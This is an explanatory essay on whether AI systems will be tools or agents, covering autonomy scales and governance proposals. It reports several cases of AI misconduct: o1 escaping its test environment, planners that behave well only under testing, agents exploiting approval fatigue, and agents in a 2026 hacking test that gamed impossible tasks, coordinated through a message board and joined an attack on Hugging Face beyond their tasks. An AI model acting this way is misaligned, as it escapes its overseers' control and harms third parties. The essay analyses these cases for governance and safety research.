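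The story's actual ending also supports the case for tools. The developer could read the script and decline to run it, and nothing was trying to change that decision. Veedrac acknowledges that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent wanted the script to run. The protection lasts only while people keep reading scripts before running them, and they may have strong reasons to stop.

### Two arguments that agents will win

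In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to outcompete tools of the kind Karnofsky proposed. The economic claim is that acting is worth more than advising. Users of a map program want to be at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that.

An adviser also has to wait for the person it advises. Suppose a program takes one second to choose a trade and a trader takes one second to approve it. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.01, so the firm trades only about twice as fast. Then removing the trader cuts the total to 0.01 seconds, which is about 100 times faster again. The firm therefore gains more speed from removing the trader as the program gets faster.

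People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of hacking may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

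The technical claim is that a system that can choose what to learn and what to compute becomes better even at giving advice. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the program can choose the temperatures, it can always test the middle of the remaining range and find the answer to within a degree after ten tests. With random temperatures, it would typically need more than a thousand tests.

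Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to spend on a hard problem. A training program can choose which examples to use next, and another program can choose the network's design. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern also gives a short general proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only communicate. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

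Gwern's argument uses "action" very broadly. Giving more weight to some words in a sentence does not bring a network any closer to outside actions such as ordering chemicals, and a program that picks its own training images may affect nothing outside its computer. Many of the examples show that selection is useful, and someone who wants only tools could accept that. The most important examples for safety are systems that need data they can get only by running experiments or dealing with people.

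Most of the research Gwern cites is also older than today's chatbots, whose models learned a great deal by predicting a fixed collection of text. Some critics therefore expect large predictors to do most of the intellectual work, with agents calling on them when something has to be done.

### What companies have built

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work without continuous user input, make at least three tool calls in a row by itself, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The Index also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports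 that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but that their use of agents was still at an early stage.

Companies are clearly building agents, as Gwern predicted, but the Index can't show that agents are displacing tools, because it lists only agents. Comparing it with the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), can't measure growth either, because the newer edition has stricter criteria and covers fewer systems in more depth.

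The Index shows where companies have kept people involved. Command-line coding tools ask before they edit files or run commands. Some browser agents stop only for risky steps such as logging in or paying, and others give the user no easy way to intervene until they finish. In business products, a person usually designs the workflow, and the agent may then run on its own whenever an email arrives or a record changes. This pattern fits a moderate version of the economic claim, in which companies tend to keep a person involved where a mistake would be serious, but not where waiting for one would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

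A direct test of the technical claim would give two systems the same computing budget, let only one choose its examples and experiments, and compare the quality of their advice. The deployment figures are weak, indirect evidence. Almost all of the 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also power popular chatbots. This fits the critics' division of labour, although developers also train such models with rewards, so they aren't pure predictors of text.

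Two sources also give weak support to Gwern's view. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023) that a model able to browse the internet and revise its queries may give much more accurate answers than one that can't. Such a model's advice improves because it chooses its own data, though the paper reports no measurements. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on AI risk, makes the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows a model getting past an obstacle on its own initiative, but it doesn't show that a tool with equally good training would have been less capable.

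### Degrees of agency

The same model can run in a chatbot, with a person approving its actions, or in an unattended loop, so many researchers describe agency as a matter of degree. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: working from loosely specified instructions, affecting the world without a person in between, pursuing goals, and planning over long periods. Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They see no clear line between agents and a model like GPT-4.

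A single overall degree would hide important differences, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile with four separate scores:

- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without outside direction. It runs from 0 to 5.
- **Efficacy** combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. It also runs from 0 to 5. An agent with limited powers over physical objects scores 3, the same as one with greater powers that can act only through people.
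- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, at 0, to generating new goals without limit, at 5.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks that the system can handle.

Feng and colleagues focus on autonomy, which they define by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate their levels of autonomy with one example, in which a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI. The request and the agent's model and tools are the same at every level.

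| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks the user which topics to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only for things like passwords or permission |
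| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Autonomy in this sense is a design decision, and Feng and colleagues separate it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. A much more powerful agent may have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

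These schemes make it possible to compare a chatbot with a coding agent. Suppose that the same model helps to fix a failing test in three different arrangements. One plausible scoring is:

| | Chatbot suggests an edit and the user makes it | Coding agent in a sandbox asks before risky steps | Coding agent works on a live website with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
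| Goal complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The chatbot and the sandboxed agent get the same efficacy score for different reasons. The chatbot can affect the website only through its user. The sandboxed agent can make large changes, but only inside a test environment that engineers can reset. Moving that agent to the live website doubles its efficacy score without any change to the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect efficacy to vary with the environment, though they distinguish only simulated, human-mediated and physical environments. A live website doesn't quite fit any of these. The table lists it as physical because the agent's changes last and some may be impossible to undo.

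The two autonomy scales also differ in the last column, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some browser agents at levels 4 to 5 out of 5. They use different scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define full autonomy as performing *all* tasks without oversight or control. Feng and colleagues define it as the user being unable to take part in the task at hand. A browser agent could therefore reach the top of Feng and colleagues' scale while doing a single task, such as booking a restaurant table.

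Measuring autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues suggest giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then gradually increasing the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough, and setting its level by how much help it needed. But a weak agent would fail the first round and get a low autonomy score even though it carries on without asking anyone. The method therefore partly measures capability, which the levels are supposed to leave out.

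A high level of user involvement doesn't guarantee safety. An approver who has clicked "yes" 200 times may stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this, and note that an agent that needs only simple approval to act may be about as risky as one that needs none.

### The case for a sharp line

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors singled out a category they called long-term planning agents. They meant algorithms designed to produce plans and rank them by how well each is predicted to serve a given goal over a long period. They proposed that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable systems of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them.

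Their reason is that a capable planner with a harmful long-term goal might, like a deceptive mesa-optimizer, behave well only during safety tests, and a test in which it could act freely might itself be dangerous. Inspectors can therefore learn about a low-scoring system by testing it but can't rely on tests of a high-scoring one, so the two differ in more than degree.

A sharp line also prevents a gradual slide towards more autonomy. A company might first let its coding agent edit files without asking, then install software, then run all weekend. Each change looks small compared with the previous version, and on a scale with no threshold, nobody has a reason to stop at any particular point. Someone eventually has to choose a cutoff anyway, as Staufer and colleagues did when they required three tool calls in a row.

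But a definition that covers only algorithms *designed* for long-term planning may miss systems built in a loop. The model in Veedrac's story can't plan beyond a few seconds, but the programs around it can pursue paperclips for as long as the computer runs. A coding agent told to keep a website online might likewise pursue that goal for years through a series of short tasks. Regulators who examined only the model would find no long-term planner in either case. The definition could also cover a planner that only shows its plans to people, which some readers would consider much less dangerous than an agent that acts.

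A graded scale can include a legal threshold. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, traces such scales back to one for operating undersea equipment by remote control, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of how scales can serve as a basis for regulation. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, so the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding access to a database. Certificates would therefore catch some of the changes that a rule about models would miss. They wouldn't solve the problem Cohen and his co-authors raised, though, because the independent body would still rely on tests.

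### One model, many agents

Someone has to decide what counts as one system before assigning any of these scores. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds a product around it, and the user who gives it a goal. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let it buy anything.

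Often none of these parties can see the whole system. Staufer and colleagues describe a business platform from the software company HubSpot, whose customers build their own agents on models from OpenAI. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only four had a published safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

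The problem becomes harder when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a test of hacking skills, and meant each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 of them made contact through a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

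In effect, OpenAI had built many separate loops, and the message board joined them. The board gave the agents a shared memory that no engineer had designed, so new agents could continue work that others had started. One agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, which helped the group reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

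Anyone who scored one of these agents beforehand would have recorded a limited task in a closed environment. That profile was wrong once the agents could communicate, even though nobody had changed the models. Knowing an agent's model wouldn't have been enough to predict its behaviour either, because its task and the messages it read also mattered. About 500 of the agents that used the board didn't join the attack.

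The properties of individual agents still mattered. METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and a group whose members refused to go beyond their tasks would have behaved differently. Whether the group was a single agent is debatable. It pursued a shared aim and tried new methods when old ones failed, but its members often duplicated each other's work and had tasks of their own. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked a small fraction of the relevant records, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

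To predict how a group of agents will behave, engineers need to test many agents at once, together with any services they share. They could then repeat the test with communication between them cut off to see how much of the behaviour depends on it.
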